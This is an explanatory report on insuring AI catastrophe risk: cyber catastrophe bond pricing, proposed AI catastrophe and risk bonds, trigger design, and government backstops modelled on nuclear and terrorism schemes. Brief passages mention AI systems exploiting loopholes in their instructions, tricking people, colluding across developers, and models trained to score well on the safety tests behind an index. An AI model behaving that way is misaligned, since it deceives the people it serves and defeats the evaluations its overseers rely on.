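Investors receive whatever the collateral earns, plus a spread that the sponsor pays. On the riskiest notes the spread is 10.5%, or $6.3 million a year. If Treasury bills paid 4%, investors would earn 14.5% in total.

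These notes have an indemnity trigger, meaning that payouts depend on Beazley's own loss from a single cyber event. According to Artemis, Beazley first offered the riskiest notes as cover for a share of its losses between $500 million and $600 million. On those terms, if one attack cost Beazley $550 million, investors would lose half of their $60 million principal to Beazley. At $600 million they would lose all of it. If no event cost Beazley more than $500 million by the end of 2028, they would get all of it back.

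Modellers put the chance of reaching $500 million at 2.33% a year, or about 7% over the three years. The expected loss is 2.05% of principal a year, slightly below the 2.33% chance of a loss, because some events would use up only part of the layer.

Like the trust in Hanson's proposal, the special company already holds all the money it may owe. This lets it pay when a reinsurer might not, but every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of savings.

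### What investors charge for cyber risk

The bond market compares prices with a number called the multiple, which Artemis' *Cat bond investors secured higher risk-adjusted returns in 2023 as multiple rises* defines as the spread divided by the expected loss. Beazley's three classes of notes priced as follows:

| Size | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 million | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
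| $100 million | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| $60 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Beazley pays about $25 million a year for cover from which it expects to collect an average of $3.7 million a year. It accepts the difference because the money would arrive in a year that might otherwise ruin it.

The multiple generally falls as the expected loss rises, because investors want some minimum payment for tying up their money, however small the risk. This pattern led Bodoff and Gan (2021) to call the multiple a poor pricing model. A multiple from one bond is therefore a bad guide to the price of another with a different expected loss.

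Cyber cover used to cost more. The insurer Axis paid 9.75% above the return on a Treasury fund for its two-year bond in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded* reports that Beazley's average multiple, the spread divided by the expected loss, fell from 10.71 on its 2024 bonds to 6.84 on the latest. Part of that drop reflects the newer notes' higher expected loss. At the 1.15% expected loss of the 2024 bonds, the newer prices imply a spread of about 8.3%, compared with the 12.25% Beazley paid in 2024. So the price of the same risk fell by about a third in two years, as investors got used to it. Cyber bonds still had an average multiple of 6.49 at the end of 2025, against 2.44 for the whole market.

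The cyber bond market is small and depends on a few insurers. The rating agency AM Best, quoted in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, counted $1.235 billion of cyber bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, up from $785 million a year earlier. But no new sponsor joined in 2025, and S&P's analysts thought that Axis and Swiss Re were unlikely to renew their bonds, Artemis reports. By 7 September 2026 nobody had issued a tradable cyber bond that year, though investors were still keen, according to Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026). Ordinary reinsurance had probably become so cheap that insurers had little reason to issue bonds. Beazley returned to the market on 23 November, seeking at least $200 million from a fifth bond. That same week, Evans (2026) reported in *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026*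 that the catastrophe bond market as a whole was heading for record annual issuance.

Some of these bonds may already cover AI disasters. Beazley's trigger depends on what an attack costs, so it should make no difference whether a person or an AI agent wrote the malicious software, unless the underlying policies exclude AI. This is the same silent AI exposure found in insurance policies. In July 2026, the industry was worried about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills. The investment manager Man Group argued that existing bonds could withstand the turbulence because they cover single events and start paying only at high losses, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*.

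That is reassuring for investors but less so for insurers. If AI let criminals carry out forty attacks that each cost Beazley $20 million, Beazley would lose $800 million, but the bond would pay nothing because no single attack reached $500 million. Most cyber bonds have this design, and the Geneva Association (2024) found that investors prefer to cover rare, extreme events. The exception is a $150 million bond that the insurer Chubb issued at the end of 2025, which adds up losses over a year. Its multiple was only 5.4, although AM Best would have expected the broader cover to cost more.

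### Interest that follows a safety index

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposed that developers of the most powerful models sponsor catastrophe bonds. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that varied with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. The index would draw on work by organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research, and developers would have to publish risk data and admit outside auditors. Regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of cover in order to operate, as they do for nuclear plants.

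The article estimates a price by assuming an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6. It adds the expected loss to the multiple times the expected loss:

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%, and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support between $357 million and $500 million of cover.

The formula counts the expected loss twice. The bond market defines the multiple as the spread divided by the expected loss, and the spread already includes payment for that loss. A multiple of 4 to 6 on a 2% expected loss therefore gives a spread of 8% to 12%. The article's 10% to 14% is a multiple of 5 to 7.

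| Basis for the price | Yearly cost of $100 of cover | Cover that $50 million a year buys |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers' formula, multiple of 4 | $10 | $500 million |
| AI Frontiers' formula, multiple of 6 | $14 | $357 million |
| Market definition, multiple of 4 | $8 | $625 million |
| Market definition, multiple of 6 | $12 | $417 million |
| Beazley's riskiest notes | $10.50 | $476 million |
| Beazley's riskiest notes, marked up for novelty as in 2024 | About $15.40 | About $325 million |

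The mistake matters little, since Beazley's actual price for almost the same expected loss falls inside the article's range. A new kind of bond would probably cost more, as cyber bonds did in 2024. The 2% expected loss is a weak estimate because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of attacks that cyber modellers can use. If investors thought the expected loss was 5% and wanted a multiple of 4, the same $50 million would buy only $250 million of cover.

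The cover is small either way. Split evenly among the five developers, it comes to between $71 million and $100 million each, less than the $300 million that OpenAI has reportedly arranged through ordinary insurance. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was three times the top estimate for all five together, although a disaster bond would not cover copyright claims. The cover might be large enough for the lawsuits over suicides and psychosis, but the bond is not meant for court awards to individual families.

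A $500 million bond would cover only a small part of a major cyber disaster. It would pay 5% of the damage from NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, which the US government put at about $10 billion. Lloyd's of London and risk researchers at Cambridge University estimated in 2015 that a cyberattack cutting power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States would cost $243 billion or more, of which the bond would pay about 0.2%. According to AI Frontiers, the market for AI catastrophe bonds could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most about 2% of the blackout's cost. A loss of that size exceeds the whole catastrophe bond market, so only a government could cover most of it.

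### AI risk bonds for today's systems

Three academics proposed a different instrument in 2026, which they call an AI risk bond. It covers "rogue behaviour" by current systems rather than hypothetical catastrophes. Rogue behaviour means documented departures from a system's stated goals or safety policies that cause harm, such as exploiting a loophole in its instructions or repeatedly giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would write its own trigger before selling the bond. If the trigger event happened, the money would go directly to the victims.

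The yield is supposed to follow the system's behaviour through investors' beliefs about it. Call the system's impact Z, which is positive for benefits and negative for harm. Investors think Z has an average of μ and a spread around that average that grows with s. They lose everything if Z falls to a threshold τ or below. With the bell-shaped logistic distribution that the proposal uses, the chance of that is

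p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

A cautious investor can put a dollar in a safe asset that returns r, or in the bond, which returns R if the trigger is not met and nothing if it is. Competition pushes R to the point where the two choices are equally attractive:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Here a measures how much investors dislike risk. Solving for the extra return that the bond has to offer gives

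R − r = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p·e^(ar))]

Suppose the impact is in billions of dollars, a is 1 and the safe asset pays 4%, so that r is 1.04.

| Bond | μ | s | τ | Chance of losing everything | Extra return investors need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | −10 | 1.8% | 3.4 points |
| Safer system | 5 | 3 | −10 | 0.7% | 1.2 points |
| More predictable system | 2 | 2.4 | −10 | 0.7% | 1.2 points |
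| Trigger that is harder to meet | 2 | 3 | −13 | 0.7% | 1.2 points |

The second and third rows show the incentive the proposal is meant to create. A developer pays less to borrow if it makes its system safer or explains it well enough for investors to be more certain of its behaviour.

A developer can get the same discount without improving its system by writing a trigger that the system is less likely to meet. The academics expect investors to demand a higher yield if the trigger is too narrow, but in their own model investors prefer narrow triggers because they lose money when the bond pays out. Victims want a broad trigger but have no say in the terms, so a regulator would have to set a minimum breadth.

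Yields would also depend on developer behaviour that auditors can observe. Under the proposal, auditors would certify only that the developer manages its risks well, because they cannot predict what an opaque system will do. They would be assigned by rotation to stop developers shopping for a lenient one. However, most of the harms the proposal describes seem too small for a bond. A Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 after Gemini wrongly named a man as the owner of a betting site, and an ordinary liability policy could cover thousands of such claims far more cheaply.

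### One attack on a power grid, three triggers

Whether the bond pays then depends on how its trigger is defined. AI Frontiers suggests three possible triggers: court decisions, measurable events and industry-wide losses. To see how they differ, suppose criminals use one developer's AI agents to break into a power company's control systems. Eight million people lose electricity for four days, at a cost of $6 billion. The criminals also used a free model from another company, and the power company had ignored a warning about the flaw they exploited. The developer has $100 million of cover from a bond with two years left.

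| Trigger | Possible terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A court orders the developer to pay more than $50 million | A ruling after six years, four years after the bond has matured |
| Parametric | An AI system cuts power to 5 million people for 48 hours | Outage figures within days, but perhaps a year to establish AI's part |
| Industry loss | Insurers lose more than $2 billion to AI in one year | Insured losses of $1.2 billion, so no payment |

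The court trigger follows the developer's own losses most closely, since it pays only when the developer owes something. The terms would have to let the special company keep investors' money past the maturity date while the case went on. They would also need a rule for settlements. If a settlement triggered payment, the developer could settle generously at the investors' expense, and if it didn't, the developer would have to take every case to a verdict to collect. A court might also blame the criminals and the power company rather than the developer, in which case the victims would get nothing from the bond.

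A parametric trigger that measured only the blackout could pay within weeks, but it would also pay for a blackout caused by an ice storm. Requiring that AI caused the blackout would bring back the investigation the trigger was supposed to avoid. The article's example of a trigger, an AI autonomously gaining access to resources above some threshold, might not cover this attack because people were directing the agents. Readers of AI Frontiers raised the same difficulty, asking what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, or if AIs from several developers worked together.

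The industry-loss trigger fails here because much of the damage isn't insured. Cyber policies commonly exclude power grid failures, and many property policies cover lost business only after physical damage. Insurers also seldom record whether AI played a part in a claim, so nobody could be sure of the total. If the trigger had worked, it would also have paid the other four developers, which AI Frontiers concedes would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

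AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who gets it. That would stop the bond from expiring too soon, but victims would still wait six years and investors would charge for having their money frozen. A panel of named experts with a deadline of perhaps six months might do better. The credit default swap market already has a similar panel, a committee of banks and investors that votes on whether a borrower has defaulted. Its members often have money at stake, so an AI panel would need stricter rules on who could serve.

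Investors in catastrophe bonds now accept some risks other than natural disasters. In mid-2026 the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of cover from the first catastrophe bond to include terrorism in the United States, according to *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever* (Evans, 2026).

### When the World Bank's trigger came too late

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show that a carefully designed trigger can still work badly. In 2017 the bank raised $320 million from bonds, plus $105 million from similar contracts called swaps, to send money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. Donors including Japan and Germany helped pay the investors, who earned a spread of 11.1% on the riskier notes.

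An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for it. Their terms required at least 20 deaths in another country, and hardly anyone had died outside Congo.

Covid-19 soon met almost every condition for a payout from the World Bank's pandemic bonds. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and a pandemic on 11 March. But the bonds could not pay out until 12 weeks after an outbreak began, and only if cases were growing fast enough in poorer countries. Growth fell short in the first official calculation, in early April. The bonds were triggered on 17 April, when about 140,000 people had died worldwide. They released $195.84 million for 64 countries, or about $3 million each, and the last of the money arrived in the autumn. The World Bank dropped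 its plans for a second issue.

All parties to the pandemic bonds followed the contract. The waiting period and the growth test reassured investors that they would lose money only in a real pandemic, and the bonds would have cost more without them. But each added condition made it more likely that help would come late or not at all. An AI attack on a power grid could be over in four days, so a bond that paid only after evidence of spread would pay too late for emergency relief, though it could still reimburse a government that had borrowed to fund that relief.

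### Losses that coincide with a fall in AI shares

Pension funds like catastrophe bonds in large part because hurricanes hardly move the stock market. An AI disaster would probably bring down the shares of AI companies, so investors would lose on both their bonds and their shares. AI Frontiers acknowledges this problem but argues that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares.

Hedging an AI catastrophe bond by betting against AI shares is expensive. For example, an investor might hold $10 million of a bond that pays a 12% spread, or $1.2 million a year, and bet against $5 million of AI shares. If a disaster wipes out the bond and the shares fall by 40%, the bet makes $2 million, a fifth of the bond loss. If there is no disaster and the shares rise by 20%, the bet loses $1 million, most of the year's spread. Covering the whole $10 million would require a bet five times as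 large.

Catastrophe bonds for AI disasters would be a tiny share of most investors' holdings. A pension fund with 0.1% of its money in them could lose all of it with little effect on its overall returns. The fund would still want a higher spread than on a hurricane bond with the same odds of loss, because losses hurt more when other investments are falling too, as they would be in an AI disaster. The higher spread would make the coverage more expensive and keep the market small, but it would not rule the bonds out.

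Willard (2026), in *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*, reports that Luca Albertini of Leadenhall, which manages insurance-linked securities (ILS), thinks investing in these risks requires funds designed for them. It would make sense to keep AI bonds apart from hurricane bonds, since investors buy ordinary catastrophe funds to avoid stock market risk, which AI bonds may carry.

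### Whether a developer with cover would take less care

Moral hazard is the other common worry. AI Frontiers proposes to address it with the safety index, which would make a careless developer pay more every year whether or not anything went wrong. Some hurricane bonds already work similarly, adjusting their interest when the modelled risk changes.

A $100 million catastrophe bond would probably have little effect on how careful an AI developer is, for better or worse. If the safest developer pays 10% on that cover and the most reckless pays 14%, the difference is $4 million a year. Leading developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety and compliance, according to AI Frontiers, so a developer could save far more by cutting that work than it would pay in surcharge. It could also train its models to do well on the tests behind the index. But the cover would hardly make a company worth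 hundreds of billions careless, since a disaster would cost its shareholders many times as much in lost value.

Larger bonds would strengthen both effects. If regulators required each developer to carry $5 billion of cover, the most reckless would pay $200 million a year more than the safest, enough to influence how a company is run. Each developer would also have more to gain from leaving the loss to investors, so it would need to bear a substantial first share of any loss itself. Five developers would need $25 billion of cover in total, about 20 times the value of all cyber catastrophe bonds outstanding at the end of 2025.

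## Government backstops for losses too large for private insurers

Some AI losses could be too large for insurers and catastrophe bond investors to cover. Governments have sometimes provided a backstop for risks of this size, promising to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. The United States has one for nuclear accidents and another for terrorism, and several writers want one for AI.

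### One faulty model, thousands of claims

Businesses in unrelated industries now depend on the same few AI models. One model might summarise patients' notes for a hospital, screen loan applications for a bank and search old cases for a law firm. If its developer released a faulty update, all three could make mistakes in the same week. An insurer that had spread its policies across hospitals, banks and law firms would still have many policies exposed to a failure of one model.

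Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. He worries more about one AI provider's mistake causing 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Ten thousand claims of $10 million each would total $100 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 industry report that Kalinich helped write, also puts the direct losses from a severe AI event at $100 billion. The wider cost could reach trillions if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses cut back on AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* emphasizes that this is a scenario, not a forecast.

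In July 2024 a faulty update to ordinary security software from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost their systems on the same day. A faulty AI model might cause less uniform damage, because businesses use different versions, give them different instructions and check the output to different degrees. No AI fault has yet led to thousands of insurance claims, so insurers have to guess how correlated the losses would be.

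### Developers that cannot pay for the damage

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages that a court orders. Suppose a developer could raise at most $200 billion by selling everything it owned, and its next model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. An extra safety measure would cost $300 million and halve that chance. It would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth the money to society. But the developer can lose no more than $200 billion, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by only $100 million, and a developer that considered only its finances would skip it.

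Losses on this scale have happened, though not because of AI. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The largest AI companies might survive a bill the size of Katrina's, but no company could pay one the size of Covid-19's. Victims would go without most of their compensation, and developers would have too little reason to prevent the harm. Friedman adds that competition between developers makes this worse.

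The example leaves out executives' fears of prison, disgrace and losing their own shares, which give them reasons to be careful regardless of how much the company can pay. But these fears hardly grow with the size of the possible disaster, and the developer's financial loss stops growing once it is bankrupt.

### Twenty billion dollars under the nuclear rules

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when few people expected companies to build nuclear power stations without a limit on what they might owe after an accident. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) describes the system. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, which costs an average of $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share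 the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. Beyond that, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further relief.

Suppose AI companies had an exact copy of this system, with 95 contributors, and one company's model caused $20 billion of damage to the public.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The responsible company's insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
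| Industry pool | All 95 contributors, $158 million each | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Surcharge | All 95 contributors, $7.9 million each | $0.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Remainder | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | $3.7 billion | $20 billion |

The responsible company would pay about $166 million, or 0.8% of the damage, the same as each of the 94 companies that had done nothing wrong. Collecting the $15 billion pool would also take more than six years, because owners never have to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025).

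AI has fewer than 95 leading developers. If only five paid into the pool at the nuclear rate, they would raise $0.8 billion, leaving $18.7 billion of the damage uncovered. To fill the same pool, each would have to contribute about $3.2 billion. The scheme could instead collect from the many thousands of businesses that use AI, but they have far less control over how safe the models are.

The nuclear scheme has paid quickly when the damage was small. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million, well within the first layer. Reactor owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to spend years proving fault. A similar rule would help the victims of an AI disaster, who might otherwise have to show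 which company's model failed and why.

No American nuclear accident has reached the second layer of coverage. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in compensation, which the Japanese government had to help fund. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half of Fukushima's compensation cost.

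### How terrorism insurance works

Before September 11, 2001, American commercial insurance usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks that day cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, of which reinsurers paid two thirds. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism, and lenders were reluctant to finance buildings without terrorism coverage. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer this coverage and commits the federal government to reimburse part of their losses.

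Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government shares insurers' losses if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's losses exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the kinds of insurance that the programme covers, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, according to the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). If total losses pass $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers have to pay the excess, as the CRS's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* explains.

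If four insurers each earn $10 billion a year in eligible premiums and each face $5 billion of claims from one attack, each pays a $2 billion deductible and a fifth of the remaining $3 billion, or $2.6 billion in all. The government pays the other $2.4 billion of each insurer's claims. Of the $20 billion total, the insurers pay $10.4 billion and the government pays $9.6 billion. If the same $20 billion fell evenly on hundreds of insurers, most would stay below their deductibles and the government would pay little or nothing.

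The government also has to recover its money afterwards. In 2026 the industry is supposed to bear the first $58.7 billion of losses, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Sets $58 Billion Terrorism Insurance Threshold for 2026*. Since all $20 billion of losses fall below that threshold, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of what it had paid, or $13.4 billion. It would add a surcharge to commercial insurance policies, including those of businesses the attack did not affect.

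Very few AI failures would qualify for the US terrorism insurance programme. The law covers dangerous acts that people commit to coerce the population or the government, so a model that misread a million loan applications would not count. The programme excludes professional liability insurance, which might otherwise pay for some AI mistakes. It does include cyber insurance, so it could apply if terrorists used AI to attack a power grid. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the programme a poor fit even for cyberattacks and wants the Treasury to recommend a separate federal scheme.

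A temporary government backstop for AI losses would probably last as long as the one for terrorism has. Congress meant the terrorism insurance programme to last three years, while insurers learned to manage without it, but has extended it four times, with a 12-day lapse in early 2015. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) finds that private insurers still cannot absorb the risk, 24 years after the law passed. Another extension looks likely. The House passed one in June 2026, and the Senate passed its own version, which would run until 2034, in September, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. Newsroom America reported on 7 December that the House was scheduled to vote on the bill that week.

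### A backstop in stages

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI but wait to set its size until the government has collected data on AI failures and state regulators have worked out which losses businesses can't insure. The backstop would be layered like the Price-Anderson Act, with private insurance paying first, then a pool funded by the industry, and then the federal government. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests about $500 million for the private layer and a pool in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, the industry and its insurers would pay all of a $20 billion loss, and taxpayers would pay only toward a larger one.

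Deciding when such a backstop should pay would be much harder than it is for nuclear accidents. Reactors are in known locations, and a single agency oversees them. A faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses under dozens of regulators, and some of those businesses would have made mistakes of their own. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and which official certifies them. Its example is the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after the 2017 NotPetya attack. They refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, and the case settled only in January 2024.

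Starting with particular uses of AI would make the definition easier. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes cover modelled on Price-Anderson and takes health care tools and self-driving vehicles as examples. A crash or a wrong diagnosis is much easier to identify than a general "AI catastrophe". But narrow schemes would not cover a fault that hit every industry at once, and that risk is the main reason for wanting a government backstop.

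Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, doubt that AI needs government backstops. They expect private insurers to develop a market, as they did for cyber risk, and they call the worries about insurability "either exaggerated or unwarranted". CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. This understates the possible cost, because a guarantee can change how much risk companies take even if the government never has to honour it.

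### Charging developers for the risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure the very largest risks instead of private insurers. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to buy an indemnity from the government, which would cover the damage if the model caused a disaster. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, based on the chance of a disaster and the harm it would do. In the earlier example, a 0.1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster implies a fee of $2 billion. The $300 million safety measure would halve the risk and save the developer $1 billion in fees, so it would now be worth buying.

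The difficulty is finding out that the chance is 0.1%. Developers know more about their models than officials do, but they have an obvious reason to understate the danger. Trout would survey experts every year, including the developers, and pay them under a rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted:

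score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

Here the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions.

Suppose a group of experts is asked, "Is the chance of a disaster from a model of this size above 0.1%?" They all know that 40% of them will have seen worrying evidence if such models are dangerous, but only 10% will have if the models are safe. They start out thinking the two cases equally likely. An expert who has seen worrying evidence puts the chance of danger at 80% and predicts that 34% of the group will say yes. One who has seen none puts it at 40% and predicts 22%.

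If the models are in fact dangerous and everyone is honest, 40% say yes, against an average prediction of 26.2%. A yes then scores ln(40 ÷ 26.2), or 0.42, and a no scores −0.20. If the models are safe, a yes scores −0.83 and a no scores 0.16. Nobody knows in advance which case is true, so each expert weighs the two scores by their own beliefs:

| | Expected score for yes | Expected score for no |
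|---|---|---|
| Expert who has seen worrying evidence | **0.17** | −0.12 |
| Expert who has seen none | −0.33 | **0.02** |

Both kinds of expert do best by telling the truth. The rule works because people reasonably treat their own view as a sign of what others think, so an honest expert expects their answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. The full rule also rewards accurate predictions. Honesty is the best strategy only if most other people are honest, so Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers.

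A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from a good score. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so that it could lower the fee only by colluding with its rivals. He would fine anyone who colluded and reward people who reported it.

The rule rewards experts for answering honestly, but honest answers can be wrong. If the experts all overlook the same danger, they will sincerely report the wrong risk, and decades may pass without a disaster that reveals the error. The fee could also be too crude. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators paid for government indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators had no reason to run it carefully. He suggests basing the AI fee on the amount of computing used to train a model, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. Unless the survey also asked about each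 developer's precautions, a careful company and a reckless one would pay the same for models of equal size.

The fees would partly pay for safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. The government tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, but if one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula therefore favours research that many developers find useful. Spending the fees on research would also make them useful against the risk of human extinction, after which no government could compensate anyone.

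### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would make the other leading AI developers pay any damages that the developer responsible cannot. If a developer caused $20 billion of damage and could pay only $8 billion before going bankrupt, its rivals would owe the other $12 billion, divided according to how risky each was. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the riskiest rival would pay $4.8 billion and the safest $1.2 billion. State funds that protect policyholders when an insurer fails work similarly, by collecting from the surviving insurers.

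Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others. Developers might agree to outside audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, or set up a joint insurer, as many of America's largest law firms have done for malpractice, and charge careless members more. The nuclear industry gives some reason to think this could work. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because another accident would have threatened them all.

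AI developers might find it harder to cooperate than utilities do, because utilities in different regions rarely compete for the same customers, while AI companies do and guard the details of their models closely. Friedman suggests exempting AI developers' safety agreements from competition law, but the exemption could also help established companies keep newcomers out. The scheme would do little about a developer abroad whose government ignored American judgments. As Friedman acknowledges, it also depends on courts finding developers liable.

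Friedman suggests estimating riskiness in the formula from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Those figures measure how big a company is, so a large, careful developer might owe more than a small, reckless one.

### Whether a guarantee encourages recklessness

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it a subsidy because it caps reactor owners' liability for a severe accident. It is hard to tell whether the cap has made owners less careful. The safety record is good, but that may be because the NRC inspects reactors and because an accident can destroy a plant worth billions, even if insurers compensate the neighbours. Three Mile Island's owner lost a reactor that had only recently entered service. An AI developer could withdraw a faulty model and release another, so it would have less of its own property at stake.

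The terrorism programme looks more like a subsidy. Insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury, and paid the government nothing in advance for its guarantee. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that the programme has created moral hazard, as CSIS reports. Repaying the government through a surcharge doesn't help much, because cautious and careless policyholders pay it alike. The same design would probably do more harm in AI, because developers decide what to build and how thoroughly to test it, while office owners can do little about whether terrorists attack.

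Supporters reply that developers already have a free guarantee. Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to leave the victims of a huge disaster without help, or to let an essential industry collapse. If taxpayers will pay anyway, it is better to charge developers for the cover beforehand. Friedman similarly argues that developers can already leave part of their losses to the public, and that shared liability would move that cost to rivals, who would have a reason to object.

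The strength of these replies depends on how much the responsible company has to pay. The next table assumes that there are five leading developers, that one causes $20 billion of damage with a model that had a 0.1% chance of doing so, and that this developer can pay at most $8 billion.

| Arrangement | Responsible developer pays | Others pay |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $8 billion | Victims bear $12 billion |
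| Nuclear rules, with 95 contributors | $0.17 billion | The other contributors and insurers pay $16.1 billion, and $3.7 billion has no payer |
| CSIS's layers, with five developers sharing a $20 billion pool equally | $3.9 billion | Rivals pay $15.6 billion and insurers $0.5 billion |
| Friedman's shared liability | $8 billion | Rivals pay $12 billion |
| Trout's indemnity | A $20 million fee in advance | The government pays $20 billion |

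The nuclear rules compensate victims much better than no scheme would, but they take away most of the company's reason to be careful. Friedman's plan compensates victims in full, as long as the responsible company's rivals have the money, and still makes that company pay everything it can. Trout's fee gives the right incentive only if the estimate of the risk is about right. An AI backstop could sensibly copy the order of the nuclear layers, but not the low cap on what the company at fault has to pay.

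Friedman accepts that bankruptcy may sometimes be the wrong result, for instance if hostile buyers could acquire a failed developer's models and staff. He suggests that the money from the developer's rivals could then be a loan, repaid over time. This would keep the company in business without forgiving the debt, although lenders and shareholders might expect the government to ease the terms later.

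### What governments have done

China has done more than most countries to encourage AI insurance. On 2 March 2026 four government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for new technologies, according to CSIS. The guidelines list AI as a priority, alongside fields such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion, and call for a national system of risk reserves, starting with pilots in the Beijing, Shanghai and Pearl River Delta regions. PICC, a large state-controlled insurer, already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content has infringed copyright, misused someone's likeness or damaged a reputation.

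These measures are meant to make companies adopt AI faster, and PICC covers mostly modest kinds of claim. A reserve is money set aside for expected claims, whereas a backstop is a promise to pay the remaining losses after a disaster. CSIS doesn't report any such promise in the guidelines. The Chinese state might well rescue PICC after a huge loss, since it controls the company, but that would be the same kind of unpriced guarantee that Trout wants to replace.

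By early December 2026 no government was known to have adopted a backstop for AI losses. Some existing schemes might unintentionally cover AI disasters. Pool Re, Britain's government-backed terrorism insurance pool, has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018, and the American terrorism insurance programme could cover a certified cyberattack that used AI. Neither would pay if a widely used model failed without an attack.

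## What the prices of these contracts reveal about AI risk

Trout would estimate the chance of an AI disaster by surveying experts. Others would infer it from prices, because people who trade with their own money have a reason to be right. Although nobody yet trades contracts on the largest AI risks, bond yields, bets on unemployment and insurers' refusals to offer coverage already provide some evidence. All of this evidence is harder to interpret than it looks.

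### Prices as a public warning

Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, wants his certificates to insure workers and also to warn the public through their prices. Dividing the price of a worker's certificate by the price of a whole fund share gives a rough probability that machines will take most jobs by the certificate's deadline. Suppose a share costs $100 and the certificates for 2030, 2035 and 2040 cost $1, $3 and $8. Investors then seem to see a 1% chance by 2030, a further 2% chance in the next five years and 5% in the five after that. If the 2030 certificate jumped to $10 in a week, everyone, including workers who had never bought one, would know that something had alarmed people with money at stake.

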